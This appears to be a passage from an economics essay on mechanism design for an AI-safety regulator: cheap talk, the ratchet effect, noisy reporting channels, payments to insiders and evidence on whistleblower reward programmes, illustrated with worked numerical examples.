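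The two sides may not reach the best equilibrium. There is also one with two intervals, and there is always a "babbling" equilibrium in which the regulator ignores everything the insider says. Wolitzky describes an argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel for expecting the most informative equilibrium. The argument is that an insider who sees no danger should not want to prove it. With two intervals, that insider gets a response of 0.2 but would like 0.05, and so would want to prove that the danger is 0. With three intervals, the response is 0.067, which is closer to 0.05 than 0 is, so the insider would rather stay vague. This is a plausible way to choose between equilibria, but it doesn't help an agency whose hotline nobody takes seriously.

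Crawford and Sobel's existence theorem still holds, although their proof contained errors. Kono and Kandori (2021) found the errors and gave a correct proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*.

### Alarmed insiders and insiders with equity

A positive b describes an alarmed insider, who wants the regulator to act more severely than it would choose to if it knew the facts. Someone who has resigned over safety may well be like this. An employee with a lot of equity probably has a negative b and wants a milder response. The intervals for a bias of −0.05 are the mirror image of those for 0.05:

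| Message | Danger, if an alarmed insider sends it | Regulator's response | Danger, if an insider with equity sends it | Regulator's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 | 0 to 0.533 | 0.267 |
| Middle | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 | 0.533 to 0.867 | 0.700 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 | 0.867 to 1 | 0.933 |

People are most informative when they report against their bias. If an alarmed insider calls a model harmless, the regulator can estimate the danger quite precisely, but a strong warning from the same person could mean a danger level anywhere in more than half the scale. Equity holders are biased toward reassurance, so their reassuring reports are the ones that leave more than half the scale open, and a grave warning from one of them warrants a severe response.

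The regulator needs to know which kind of insider it is talking to, because it should respond to "high" with 0.733 for one kind and 0.933 for the other, and to "low" with 0.067 and 0.267 respectively. Real insiders can be hard to classify. An employee may hold shares worth millions and also be frightened of the product, and if a tip is anonymous, the regulator can't use the sender's identity to work out their bias.

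### An employee whom the regulator will question again

Even if a report has mild consequences at first, the regulator can use it again later. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) studies this with a firm that carries out the same kind of project for a regulator in two periods. The firm's cost is its natural cost level, which only the firm knows, minus its manager's effort. The regulator sees the final cost and pays it plus a fee, but cannot tell whether a low cost comes from a low natural cost level or from hard work.

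If the firm reveals in the first period that its costs are naturally low, the regulator sets a second-period fee that just covers the manager's effort and leaves no profit. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole connect it to centrally planned economies, where planners revised a firm's incentive scheme based on its past performance. Laffont and Tirole mention garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive.

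A firm can profit by pretending that its natural costs are higher than they are. Suppose an effort of e costs the manager e²/2, the ideal effort is 1, and the regulator therefore pays a fee of 0.5. A firm that has passed for one with natural costs 0.1 higher can hit its second-period target with an effort of only 0.9. This costs the manager 0.405, so the firm keeps 0.095. The firm loses something by pretending in the first period, but this loss grows roughly with the square of the exaggeration, while the later profit grows in proportion to the exaggeration. A small exaggeration is therefore always profitable, for much the same reason as in Lovén and Tarkoma's result about scores.

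If the regulator pays for candour in advance, a less efficient firm can imitate an efficient one, collect the generous first payment and leave before the harsh second-period terms apply. Laffont and Tirole prove that when natural costs can take any value in a range, no first-period scheme gets every firm to reveal its cost. A regulator that could commit would offer the same contract in both periods and ignore what it had learned in the first. Laffont and Tirole's main reason for assuming that the regulator cannot commit is that governments change.

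A two-year version of the running example shows the same thing. Suppose the agency can only restrict models this year but will be able to halt them next year. The same employee knows about the same model in both years, and the payoffs in the table apply to each year separately. An employee who reports the danger gets −2 this year and −12 next year, or −14 in total. One who calls the model safe, and is believed, gets −5 each year, or −10 in total. If only this year counted, telling the truth would be better. If the employee gives next year a weight of d relative to this year, telling the truth is at least as good as lying only when −2 − 12d ≥ −5 − 5d, or d ≤ 3/7 (about 0.43). Someone about to sell their shares and leave the industry might give next year that little weight. Employees who expect to spend years at the lab, who also have the most to tell, probably give it more.

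Truthful reporting can fail even if the agency gains no new legal powers. An engineer who explains a skipped test clearly and helpfully also shows the agency that she understands the testing process and is willing to talk. The agency then calls her about the next test, perhaps with a subpoena. Each call makes it easier for her employer to guess who is helping, so she is safer giving an accurate but unhelpful answer.

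The effect depends on old answers staying useful. If each year's model had risks unrelated to the last one's, the regulator could not use this year's report against the employee next year. But much of what an employee knows about a lab's testing habits, managers and training methods carries over from one model to the next. Laffont and Tirole mention work by Baron and Besanko on a regulator that is not fully bound but has to treat the firm "fairly" in the second period. In that setting, firms can reveal their private information in the first period, so even a partial restraint on the regulator may help.

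### Where truth survives

A regulator without commitment will still hear the truth from some people. Wolitzky shows that if the regulator has a single best response to each type of insider, cheap talk has a fully truthful equilibrium exactly when every type likes the response to the truth at least as much as the response it would get by claiming to be any other type. This condition can hold even when the insider and the regulator want different things.

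In the running example, the condition fails because the insider who knows of a danger gets −12 from a halt and −5 from no action. Suppose this insider has little equity, so that a halt gives only −4. The insider still likes restrictions best, at −2, but now prefers a halt to no action. The insider then does best by telling the truth, and the regulator loses only 1.2 even without commitment, the same as if it were fully informed. The insider also reports truthfully if the regulator has no power to halt models, because the regulator then restricts a dangerous model, as the insider wants. In that case the regulator loses 1.8.

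So the argument applies only to insiders who would be worse off after an honest report than after a successful lie. A former employee who has sold all their shares, has nothing to fear from the lab and worries about the model can often tell the truth.

Small biases may also be harmless when the true state can take only a few widely spaced values. In one of Wolitzky's examples, the state can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, an insider who sees 0 gains by claiming 1/4, because the response is then 1/16 away from their ideal instead of 3/16. With a bias of 0.05, the same lie would put the response 0.20 away from their ideal, compared with 0.05 for the truth, so everyone is honest. The danger itself must be limited to spaced values for this to work, so a questionnaire with four boxes does not help if the danger can fall anywhere between them.

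Some insiders want the same thing whatever the facts are, such as a former employee who wants the regulator to investigate the lab as often as possible. The regulator has no reason to believe this person's warning that a particular model is dangerous, but it might believe a comparison between models. Wolitzky illustrates the idea, which he takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, with a seller who has two goods and a buyer who will buy at most one. The seller only wants a sale. If the seller says which good is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the seller has no reason to lie because naming either good is equally persuasive. Similarly, the former employee could credibly say which of two models is more dangerous.

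Wolitzky doubts how robust this is, and the doubt seems right. The seller tells the truth despite being indifferent between the two answers, so any small private motive, such as a former employee's dislike of one of the two teams, could determine which one they give.

### Do people lie as much as the theory predicts?

Experiments suggest that many people do not always lie when they would benefit from it, although the theory so far assumes they do. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* cites several laboratory studies, including one by Uri Gneezy from 2005, as evidence that people dislike lying in itself.

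Gneezy had one participant tell another which of two options would pay the other person more. Only the sender knew the payments, and earned more if the receiver chose the worse option. A self-interested sender who expected the receiver to follow the advice would therefore have lied. The share who lied was 36% when a lie gained the sender $1 and cost the receiver $1, 17% when it gained the sender $1 and cost the receiver $10, and 52% when it gained the sender $10 and cost the receiver $10. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-yi Wang tested a simplified version of Crawford and Sobel's game in 2006. As the theory predicts, messages became less informative as the gap between the sender's and receiver's interests grew. But senders revealed more, and receivers trusted them more, than in even the most informative equilibrium.

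This is encouraging, though the stakes were tiny compared with an AI researcher's equity. In Gneezy's experiment, the share of people who lied tripled when lying earned them $10 instead of $1 and the harm stayed the same.

In the running example, a regulator that cannot commit would need seven in eight insiders to be honest to do as well as one that can. Suppose that a share h of insiders tell the truth even when it hurts them and that the rest lie when lying benefits them. If half are honest, the regulator halts the dangerous models that they report but still has to restrict all the others, because a model reported as safe has a 0.18 probability of being dangerous. Its expected loss is 2.9, only slightly better than the 3.2 it would face with no honest insiders. Once h passes two-thirds, claims of safety become credible enough for the regulator to leave those models alone, and its expected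 loss is 6 − 4.8h. To match the 1.8 that it would get from a binding promise to restrict, it needs h = 0.875. Those honest insiders would have to report a danger knowing that a halt would follow, and each would end up with −12, while a colleague who lied would get −5.

In addition, a dislike of lying helps only when someone asks a direct question, because an employee who knows of a danger and never contacts the hotline has not lied to anyone.

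## What can a regulator without commitment still learn?

A regulator without commitment can still learn something by relying on honest insiders. It can also arrange for reports to be less conclusive. A plain report of danger makes the regulator certain enough to halt the model. If the same report left some doubt, the regulator might choose restrictions instead, even without having committed to them, and an insider who expected restrictions would have no reason to lie.

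### Answers that are true only some of the time

Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, proved the first general theorem of this kind. A designer faces one agent, who has private information and belongs to one of finitely many types. The designer can bind itself on some decisions and chooses the others freely after hearing from the agent. Evans and Reiche (2007), in *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, state the result precisely. Take any efficient equilibrium of any scheme, however many messages the scheme allows. Some direct mechanism then has an equilibrium in which every type of agent gets the same payoff and the designer gets the same or more. (An equilibrium is *efficient* here if no other equilibrium of the scheme gives the designer more while leaving each type's payoff unchanged.)

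The regulator can still ask insiders for their type directly instead of using elaborate forms, but it can't rely on the answer. An insider may lie some of the time, even though telling the truth remains one of their best strategies.

A small case shows how the proof works. Suppose there are two equally likely types and three messages, which leave the designer 20%, 50% or 80% sure that the agent is of the first type. Both types must sometimes send each message, so both find all three equally good. If we drop the middle message, we can divide its senders between the other two in proportions that keep those beliefs at 20% and 80%. The designer then responds to each remaining message as before, so neither type of agent is worse off. The designer isn't worse off either, because if moving senders out of the middle message hurt it, moving some in would have helped, and the original equilibrium would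 not have been efficient. Repeating this step removes surplus messages until there are no more messages than types.

Doval and Skreta point out that the proof requires finitely many types and an equilibrium that gives the designer the highest payoff possible given the agent's payoff. The theorem can also fail when several insiders each have private information.

### An employer who cannot promise how hard the work will be

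In *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication* (2003 working paper, published in a journal in 2007), Bester and Strausz return to an example from their first paper. An employer hires a worker who is slow or fast with equal probability, and only the worker knows which. The employer can commit to a wage, but it chooses the speed of work, y, after hearing the worker's answer.

At speed y, a slow worker produces 10y − y² for the employer and a fast worker produces 10y − y²/4, before wages. The effort costs a slow worker y²/5 and a fast one y²/6, and neither will take a job whose wage doesn't cover that cost. Once the employer has fixed the wage, it has no reason to consider the cost of effort when choosing the speed. If it thinks the worker is slow with probability p, its best speed is 20/(1 + 3p). This is 5 for a worker who is certainly slow, 20 for one who is certainly fast,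 and 8 if the employer has learned nothing.

The employer's profit depends on what it learns and what it can promise:

- If the worker always tells the truth, the speeds are 5 and 20. A wage of 5 covers a slow worker's effort. A fast worker needs 67.5, of which 66.67 covers the effort and 0.83 matches what that worker could gain by passing for slow. The employer makes 50 − 25 − 5 = 20 from a slow worker and 200 − 100 − 67.5 = 32.5 from a fast one, or 26.25 on average.
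- If the employer learns nothing, the speed is 8 and the wage must be 12.8 for a slow worker to accept. The employer makes 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 64 − 12.8 = 27.2.
- If a slow worker says "slow" only half the time, the employer that hears "fast" still puts the chance of a slow worker at one in three, and asks for a speed of 10. The wages are 5 after "slow" and 20 after "fast". A slow worker breaks even either way and is willing to randomise, while a fast worker prefers to say "fast". The employer makes 0.25 × 20 + 0.25 × (−20) + 0.5 × 55 = 27.5.
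- If the employer could also bind itself to speeds, it would promise 4.05 and 12, with wages of 3.29 and 24.55. It would make 20.82 from a slow worker and 59.45 from a fast one, or about 40.1 on average.

Bester and Strausz give 27.5 as the most the employer can get from direct questions without commitment. The employer does worse when the worker is fully honest than when it learns nothing, because an employer that knows its worker is fast will demand a speed of 20. Everyone can foresee this, so the employer has to pay for far more effort than it would have chosen to buy. If the employer is still somewhat unsure about the worker, it demands less and pays lower wages.

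### A channel that adds the noise

Relying on the worker to create this doubt is expensive. A slow worker randomises only if both answers are equally good for them, so the wage after "fast" has to fully cover a slow worker's effort. Fast workers collect the same wage, even though the job is easier for them.

The second paper therefore adds a *noisy channel*, an intermediary that takes the agent's report and passes on a message that it sometimes alters at random. Everyone knows the rule for altering reports, but the designer sees only the message. With such a channel, the designer can again assume that the agent reports truthfully. The proof reuses the machine from the revelation principle. If a type of agent used to randomise between messages, the agent now reports its type to the channel, which randomises with the same odds. Unlike the original machine, the channel passes on only the resulting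 message, not the type. The designer gets the same message as before and acts the same way.

A channel can also do better than the agent's own randomising. Suppose it turns half of all "slow" reports into "fast", so that the employer's beliefs and speeds are the same as when the worker randomised. The employer can pay 6.25 after "slow" and 18.75 after "fast". A slow worker gains 1.25 if the channel leaves the report alone and loses 1.25 if the channel alters it. The worker only needs to break even on average, because the worker no longer chooses between the two outcomes. The employer's profit rises from 27.5 to 28.1.

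Profit rises a little further with fewer altered reports. Bester and Strausz prove that the best possible channel alters 35 in 172 "slow" reports, or about 20%, and no "fast" ones. The speeds are then 5 and 13.3, the wages are 6.0 and 31.2, and the profit is 71645/2496, or about 28.7. They also show that, under their assumptions about payments and preferences, a channel never needs more than 2n − 1 different messages for n types, and often needs only n.

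The worker must accept the job before the channel produces its message. A slow worker whose report comes out as "fast" loses about 4.0 and would leave if the contract allowed it.

### The channel in the running example

Suppose there are 40 AI models like the one in the running example, 12 dangerous and 28 safe. For each model, an insider reports to a channel. The channel passes on every report of danger, but changes a random 3 in 28 reports of safety to "danger".

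If the insiders are truthful, the regulator hears "danger" about 15 models, of which 12 are dangerous, so it is 80% sure of danger in each case. Its total loss would be 12 × 6 + 3 × 2 = 78 if it restricted all 15, and 12 × 4 + 3 × 10 = 78 if it halted them all. Restricting is therefore sequentially rational, but only just. The other 25 models are certainly safe, so the regulator leaves them alone at no loss. Its average loss per model is 78/40 = 1.95, compared with 3.2 when it learns nothing and 1.8 under a binding promise to restrict only the models that insiders call dangerous.

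Both types of insider do best by telling the truth:

| What the insider knows | Payoff from the truth | Payoff from lying |
|---|---|---|
| The model is dangerous | −2 | 25/28 × (−5) + 3/28 × (−2) = −4.68 |
| The model is safe | 3/28 × (−2) = −0.21 | −2 |

Staying silent is no better. If silence tells the regulator nothing, it restricts the model, and either type gets −2.

The insiders could not create this noise themselves. If the regulator asked every insider with a safe model to randomize privately and raise a false alarm with probability 3/28, none would comply, because a false alarm lowers the insider's payoff by 2. The 2001 theorem allows partly true answers, but only from an insider who is indifferent between the answers. Without payments, the running example has no such insider, which is why hinting failed.

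An insider who reports safety, but whose report reaches the regulator as "danger", will want to call and explain. The call achieves no more than hinting did, because insiders who know of a danger would make the same call.

A channel with three messages does better still. It turns about 28% of the reports of danger into "grave danger" and passes on the rest as "danger". It also turns about 8% of the reports of safety into "danger". The regulator halts a model after "grave danger" and restricts it after "danger", which again leaves it 80% sure that the model is dangerous. Because some dangerous models are now reported as "grave danger", the channel needs fewer false alarms to keep the regulator in doubt about the others. The average loss is about 1.74, the lowest any channel can reach in this example. This is below the 1.8 from the plain binding promise but above the 1.62 from the best binding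 rule, with its 0.3 lottery. But an insider who knows of a danger is then exactly indifferent between lying and telling the truth. This makes the design as fragile as the lottery, so the channel with two messages is the safer choice.

### Beliefs as the channel's output

Bester and Strausz's first two results leave open what messages a channel should send when the parties will meet again. Doval and Skreta answer this in the 2022 version of their paper. Their designer can commit to the current period's mechanism but not to any later one. In each period the agent sends a private report, and the mechanism then produces a public message and an action. Doval and Skreta prove that the message can always be a posterior belief. In the running example, the channel could print "0.8" instead of "danger" and "0" instead of "safe", and these would be the regulator's probabilities after seeing the message.

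Beliefs are enough because two messages that leave the designer with the same belief carry the same information about the agent. Any other difference between the messages can only help to randomize the choice of action or coordinate what happens later, and a public lottery can do both.

The design of a scheme then becomes a choice of which beliefs to create and how often. The choice has to meet four conditions:

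- *Participation.* Each type does at least as well by taking part as by staying out.
- *Truth-telling.* No type gains by reporting another type.
- *Bayes' rule.* The beliefs average out to the original odds. In the running example, the regulator ends up at 0.8 with probability 0.375 and at 0 with probability 0.625, and 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.3.
- *Sequential rationality.* Whatever the designer cannot promise must be its best choice at the belief it then holds.

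Only the last condition, which uses Bayes' rule to track what the designer learns, comes from the lack of commitment. With full commitment, this tracking is unnecessary because the designer can always ignore what it has learned. Doval and Skreta note that a designer without full commitment faces a trade-off. The more closely it fits its action to the agent's type, the more it has to learn about that type, and it will use this knowledge later.

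They compare the designer to someone managing two people, the agent with the information and the designer's own future self, whose choices no contract controls. Roger Myerson had shown in 1982 that noise can be essential when a scheme must both draw information from one person and influence another person's unobserved actions. A regulator is in this position even if the same official is in charge throughout.

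Doval and Skreta's main application is a seller who meets the same buyer twice. If the seller posts a price in the first period and the buyer refuses it, the seller learns that the buyer values the good less than that price and charges less in the second period. Buyers who foresee the price cut wait for it. They show that, under certain conditions, a patient seller does better by rationing, so that buyers who value the good moderately get it only with some probability in the first period. If there is no sale, the seller can't tell whether the buyer values the good little or was unlucky, and so need not cut the price as much.

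The two-year version of the running example works similarly. When the regulator asked directly, an employee told the truth only if next year mattered little. Suppose the employee uses the channel instead, and the regulator never sees the original report. After a "danger" message, the regulator is 80% sure in both years that the model is dangerous, so it restricts the model in both. An employee with a dangerous model loses 2 a year by telling the truth and usually loses 5 a year by lying, so lying is worse however much the employee cares about next year.

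In this model, both the designer and the agent see the channel's message. Doval and Skreta explain that if only the designer saw it, the designer would have private information that its next offer could reveal. Nobody has yet worked out how this would change the results. The theorem does not cover a regulator that keeps the channel's messages confidential.

### What a promise would still add

In the running example, the channel recovers 1.25 of the 1.4 that the regulator gains from a binding promise to restrict. In the labour example, it closes only about a tenth of the gap between 27.5 and 40.1. Much of the difference comes from false alarms. The regulator loses 2 when it restricts a safe model. But when the best channel turns "slow" into "fast", the employer sets a speed of 13.3 for a slow worker, and output falls from 25 to about −43. Because this loss is so large, the employer can create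 only a little doubt.

*The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) gives a condition that guarantees commitment adds nothing. In the simplest version, the agent has finitely many strategies. If a slight change to the best rule the designer could bind itself to changes the designer's payoff only slightly, some equilibrium without commitment is just as good. The best binding rule in the running example, the 0.3 lottery, does not meet this condition, because the regulator's loss jumps from 1.62 to 6.0 if it halts models even slightly more often.

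The regulator passes the test when the insider has so little equity that a halt costs them only 4. Such an insider prefers a halt to an unchecked danger, so small changes to the best rule don't alter the report, and commitment adds nothing. A regulator can use the test to decide where it most needs a law. It probably needs one to bind itself if a slightly harsher response would silence its informants.

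### Someone has to keep the raw reports

The weak point of this approach is that the channel needs commitment too. Someone has to run it, apply the stated odds, keep the original reports from the regulator, and convince insiders that all this will happen. The theory assumes that such a person exists. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026), for example, assumes a mediator who knows nothing about the case and commits in advance to a rule for turning reports into recommendations. Doval and Skreta likewise assume that the current period's mechanism is binding, and refer readers to other work on designers who might break even that.

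A regulator that ran its own channel would want to read the original reports. When it hears "danger" in the running example, it expects to lose 5.2. If it then read the original report, it would halt the model after a report of danger and release it otherwise, and its expected loss would be 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. Reading the reports would reduce its average loss from 1.95 to 1.2, provided that the insiders had trusted it not to. Insiders who expected it to read them would call every model safe, and its average loss would return to 3.2.

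Insiders might also never find out if the regulator breaks its rules. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, describes Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li's concept of a *credible* mechanism, one whose organiser gains nothing by breaking the rules in ways participants cannot detect. A channel in the regulator's own office fails this standard because an insider who sees the regulator halt a model can't tell whether an official read the report or learned of the danger from another source.

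Still, a promise not to look may be easier to keep than a promise not to act. An agency that had bound itself only to restrict models would have to leave a model in use that it knew to be dangerous. With a channel, the agency is free to do whatever it thinks best at every moment, and it simply knows less. An outside body that destroys each report after passing on its message leaves nothing for a later government to open. The insider still has to believe that this body applied the odds and deleted the file, but no longer has to believe that officials will ignore a danger. The channel seems a real improvement for that reason, though only if the regulator has no power over whoever runs it. (Noise can also hide an informant from an employer, which is a separate use.)

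### False alarms and uncertain odds

Even with an honest channel, three of the 28 labs with safe models face restrictions because of a random draw. Everyone knows that one "danger" message in five is false, but nobody can tell which. A restricted lab that went to court could reasonably ask what evidence the regulator had, and the regulator would have to answer that it relied on a message from a body that deliberately falsifies some of its messages. That answer is unlikely to satisfy a judge.

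The regulator will also want to investigate before it restricts anything. If it can easily find out which three alarms are false, it will release those models and halt the other twelve, and insiders who foresee this will hide dangers again. The channel therefore works better for reporting knowledge that nobody can check, such as a researcher's judgement, than for reporting a skipped test that left a trace in the records.

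The channel's designer and the insider both need to know a great deal. Doval and Skreta assume that everything except the agent's type is common knowledge, including the odds of each type and what both sides want. A false-alarm rate of 3 in 28 leaves no room for error. If 14 of the forty models were dangerous instead of 12, a "danger" message would leave the regulator about 83% sure that the model was dangerous, and the regulator would halt it.

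A noisier channel is more robust and raises the regulator's loss only slightly. Suppose that it alters 4 in 28 reports of safety. With 12 dangerous models, the channel flags 16. Restricting those 16 gives a total loss of 80 and halting them gives 88, so the regulator has a clear reason to restrict. Its average loss is 2.0 instead of 1.95. With 14 dangerous models, the regulator would be about 79% sure that a flagged model is dangerous and would still restrict.

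A change in the regulator's priorities is harder to guard against. Suppose that, after a public scare, it loses 7 instead of 6 when it merely restricts a dangerous model. With 4 false alarms, it now loses 92 by restricting all 16 flagged models and still loses 88 by halting them, so it halts them all. If the channel had produced 5 false alarms, the regulator would still have restricted the flagged models after the scare, since it would lose 94 by restricting and 98 by halting. But the operator has to set the odds before the scare, and insiders who have already reported cannot take their reports back.

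The theorems also describe only the best equilibrium, and insiders might settle on another. If every insider calls every model safe, the channel's messages carry no information and the loss is 3.2 again. The plain binding promise to restrict avoids this problem, because insiders then prefer the truth whatever anyone expects. More elaborate binding rules may not avoid it. *Adversarial Elicitation* (2026) finds, in its own model, that the rule with the best possible outcome under full commitment may, in its worst equilibrium, do no better than having no information. A well-chosen partial commitment can rule out the uninformative equilibria, so a regulator that worries about insiders' distrust may prefer to bind itself on some matters and keep discretion on others.

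## Can the regulator buy the information if payment is all it can promise?

Payment is the easiest promise to make binding among those an insider depends on. A statute can fix the sum, a court can order the agency to pay it, and the agency can pay without leaving a dangerous model running. So consider a regulator that can commit only to a schedule of rewards. It announces what it will pay for each possible report, hears the report, pays, and then does whatever it likes with the model.

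Krishna and Morgan study this case by adding payments, but not fines, to Crawford and Sobel's model, in which the danger runs from 0 to 1 and the insider has a bias b. Bester and Strausz's theorem does not cover a continuous scale of danger, so Krishna and Morgan prove a version that does. It shows that the regulator need only ask the insider for the level of danger, although the insider may answer vaguely. No more elaborate scheme can therefore do better than the best contract they find.

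### What the whole truth costs

Take an alarmed insider, who wants a response b more severe than the regulator does. If the regulator believes a report r, it responds with severity r. An insider who exaggerates slightly gets a response closer to the one they want, which is worth 2b per unit of exaggeration. To cancel that gain, the payment has to fall by 2b for each unit by which the report rises. It cannot fall below zero, so the cheapest schedule reaches zero at the highest possible report:

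payment = 2b(1 − r).

When b = 0.05, the regulator pays 0.1 for a report of no danger, 0.06 for a report of 0.40 and nothing for a report of 1. An insider who sees a danger of 0.40 could report 0.45 and get their ideal response. They would gain 0.0025 from that response but lose 0.005 in payment, so they tell the truth. In general, a false report lowers the insider's total payoff by the square of the error, as under the Brier score.

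Payments can restore truthful reporting even when the regulator promises nothing about how it will respond to what it learns. The payments are based on the response the regulator prefers once it knows the danger exactly, so it has no reason to choose a different one.

Buying the whole truth costs the regulator too much. The average danger is 0.5, so the average payment is 2b × 0.5 = b, or 0.05. Cheap talk, with its three vague messages, cost nothing and left the regulator with a loss of about 0.016. The regulator would therefore pay about three times the loss that the whole truth would remove. Krishna and Morgan find that in this version of the model, with every danger equally likely and squared losses, the whole truth always costs more than it is worth.

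### Why the best contract buys only part of the truth

They also prove, under much weaker assumptions, that paying for full disclosure is never the regulator's best contract. The regulator pays almost nothing for exact reports of grave danger, but getting them raises the payment for every milder report, because it must pay slightly more for each report than for the next more serious one.

Suppose that the regulator instead lets anyone who sees a danger above 0.9 report only that it is above 0.9, pays nothing for that report, and responds with 0.95. The payment for every report below 0.9 can then fall by 0.0075. Not knowing the exact danger above 0.9 adds less than 0.0001 to the regulator's loss on average, but the smaller payments reduce its total loss from 0.05 to about 0.043.

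The best contract goes much further. Under Krishna and Morgan's formula with b = 0.05, the regulator should buy exact reports only of dangers below 0.228, paying between 0.002 and 0.025 for each. Above that point it pays nothing, and the insider sends one of three vague messages, which divide the rest of the scale at 0.285 and 0.543. In this version of the model, the regulator should never pay for a vague message, because the same money is better spent on exact reports. It should also never buy exact reports over more than a quarter of the scale.

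Their formulas allow a comparison of what different promises are worth when b = 0.05:

| What the regulator can promise | How it uses the promise | Its total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Listens to cheap talk | 0.0159 |
| Payment | Buys the whole truth | 0.0500 |
| Payment | Buys exact reports below 0.228 | 0.0125 |
| Action | Does whatever the insider recommends | 0.0025 |
| Payment and action | Uses the best contract of all | 0.0023 |

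A promise of money removes about a fifth of the regulator's loss under cheap talk, while a crude promise about action removes more than four-fifths. If the regulator could make only one kind of promise, it should choose payment only when the bias is above 0.244. In the published version of their paper, Krishna and Morgan stress that payment helps most when the two sides disagree moderately. At a bias of 0.25, where cheap talk conveys nothing, the best contract cuts the loss from 0.083 to about 0.061. At a bias of 0.5 or more, no information is worth paying for.

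The regulator pays an alarmed insider for reassuring reports, because that person needs no reward for sounding the alarm. By contrast, it pays an employee whose equity gives them a bias of −0.05 only for exact reports of danger above 0.772, and pays most for reports of the gravest danger. Actual whistleblower schemes reward accusations, so they suit employees with equity but strengthen the bias of insiders who are already alarmed.

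### Payments in the running example

In the running example, the binding rule to halt worked when the regulator paid 7 for each report of danger. The same payment buys the whole truth without the rule, because the regulator wants to halt anyway once it learns of a danger. But the payments average 2.1, which brings the total loss to 3.3, slightly worse than the 3.2 from hearing nothing.

A payment of 2 does better because it buys a less reliable report. Suppose the regulator pays 2 to anyone who reports danger and then restricts the model. An insider with a safe model gets −2 + 2 = 0 from a false alarm and 0 from the truth, so they are indifferent between the two and may sometimes raise a false alarm.

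Suppose insiders who know their model is safe report danger in 3 of 28 cases, as often as the noisy channel did. The regulator is again 80% sure of danger after each report and restricts the model, so its average loss from its actions is again 1.95. Insiders who know of a danger get −2 + 2 = 0 for reporting it and −5 for hiding it. Across forty models, the regulator pays 2 for each of 15 reports of danger. This adds 0.75 per model and brings its total average loss to 2.7.

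| Payment for a report of danger | Loss from the regulator's action | Average payment | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 7, and every report is true | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 2, with false alarms about 3 in 28 safe models | 1.95 | 0.75 | 2.7 |

The channel needed no payments, so it is cheaper for a regulator that can find an operator whom everyone trusts.

Krishna and Morgan's advice never to pay for vague information applies to a continuous scale, on which the regulator can always spend its money on exact reports about a short range instead. Here there are only two types, so the regulator has to choose between paying 7 for a report that is always right and paying 2 for one that is wrong one time in five.

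The cheaper scheme depends on the payment being exactly 2. If it were 1.9, insiders with safe models would stop raising false alarms. A report of danger would then be proof, the regulator would halt the model, and insiders who knew of a danger would go back to hiding it. A payment above 2 would instead attract false claims. The scheme also forces a conscientious insider to take the money. Nobody with a safe model would raise a false alarm for free, so declining the payment shows that the reported danger is real, and the regulator then halts the model.

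All these totals count a unit of reward as heavily as a unit of harm. That may be wrong for a government, because a reward moves money from one person to another, while an accident destroys something. If the regulator gave rewards less than about 95% of the weight it gives harm, the payment of 7 would beat silence. Below about 56%, it would also beat the payment of 2. In Krishna and Morgan's model with b = 0.05, paying for the whole truth beats cheap talk once the weight is below about a third. A regulator worried about a catastrophe might well give rewards a tiny weight. It would still leave the very top of the scale vague, but it should buy the truth over far more than a quarter of the scale. "Never optimal" is therefore a weaker warning than it sounds, although an agency with a fixed budget for rewards may still have to give them a heavy weight.

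### A reward that the regulator may refuse

None of this works if the regulator decides on the reward after hearing the report. By then, paying 2 will not improve its decision about the model, and refusing saves 2, so refusing is sequentially rational.

Insiders who expect this treat the reward as zero, so the scheme fails as it would with a payment of 1.9, and the regulator's loss returns to 3.2. A discretionary reward of 7 fails even more simply, because the insider would end up with a halted model and no money. An agency that hopes to hear from other insiders has some reason to pay because its reputation is at stake, but the announcement itself gives it none.

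Discretion over the amount has a similar effect. If the SEC cared only about its budget, it would always pay the minimum of its 10–30% range, so a cautious insider should count on only 10%.

The event that triggers the payment matters too. Suppose a law made the reward of 2 due only if the regulator restricted the model. After a report of danger, the regulator is 80% sure the model is dangerous and expects to lose 5.2, not counting the reward, whether it restricts or halts the model. It would halt the model to save the 2, and insiders, expecting no reward, would not report. The law should attach the reward to the report, or at least make it due after any action against the model.

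### Do rewards bring in more reports?

The best field evidence comes from the False Claims Act, a US law that lets private citizens sue companies that defraud the government and gives them 15–30% of what the government recovers. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examines more than 5,000 such lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012. It uses three appeals-court decisions, issued at different times, that made suing more lucrative in only some parts of the country. Comparing large and small rewards would not have worked, because larger frauds bring larger rewards.

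After these decisions, the affected district courts received 6.9% more lawsuits than courts elsewhere. The new cases do not look frivolous. The Department of Justice spent 36.5% longer investigating the average allegation, and the share of cases it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3%. The share of employees who first complained internally did not fall, although critics had predicted that larger rewards would make employees bypass their employers.

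Dey and colleagues also traced what happened to up to 1,168 of the whistleblowers. By the whistleblowers' own account, employers fired more than a third of them, and only 21% suffered no retaliation. In the long run, their annual income was about $6,500 lower than that of similar colleagues. The expected reward was about $140,000, which would cover more than twenty years of that loss. The income figure is rough, though, because the study used the median income of each person's neighbourhood instead of their own income.

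Earlier work supports this. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees revealed 14% of corporate frauds in sectors where the False Claims Act offered no reward, and 41% where it did, according to *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020). Those sectors differ in other ways too, so the gap probably overstates the effect of money. Rewards may also prevent wrongdoing. A researcher named Lee estimated that exposure to state versions of the Act made accounting fraud 7% less likely, with a similar effect for the SEC's programme, according to a Chicago Booth article. Spagnolo and Nyreröd surveyed the evidence on US programmes in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* and called it "rather encouraging".

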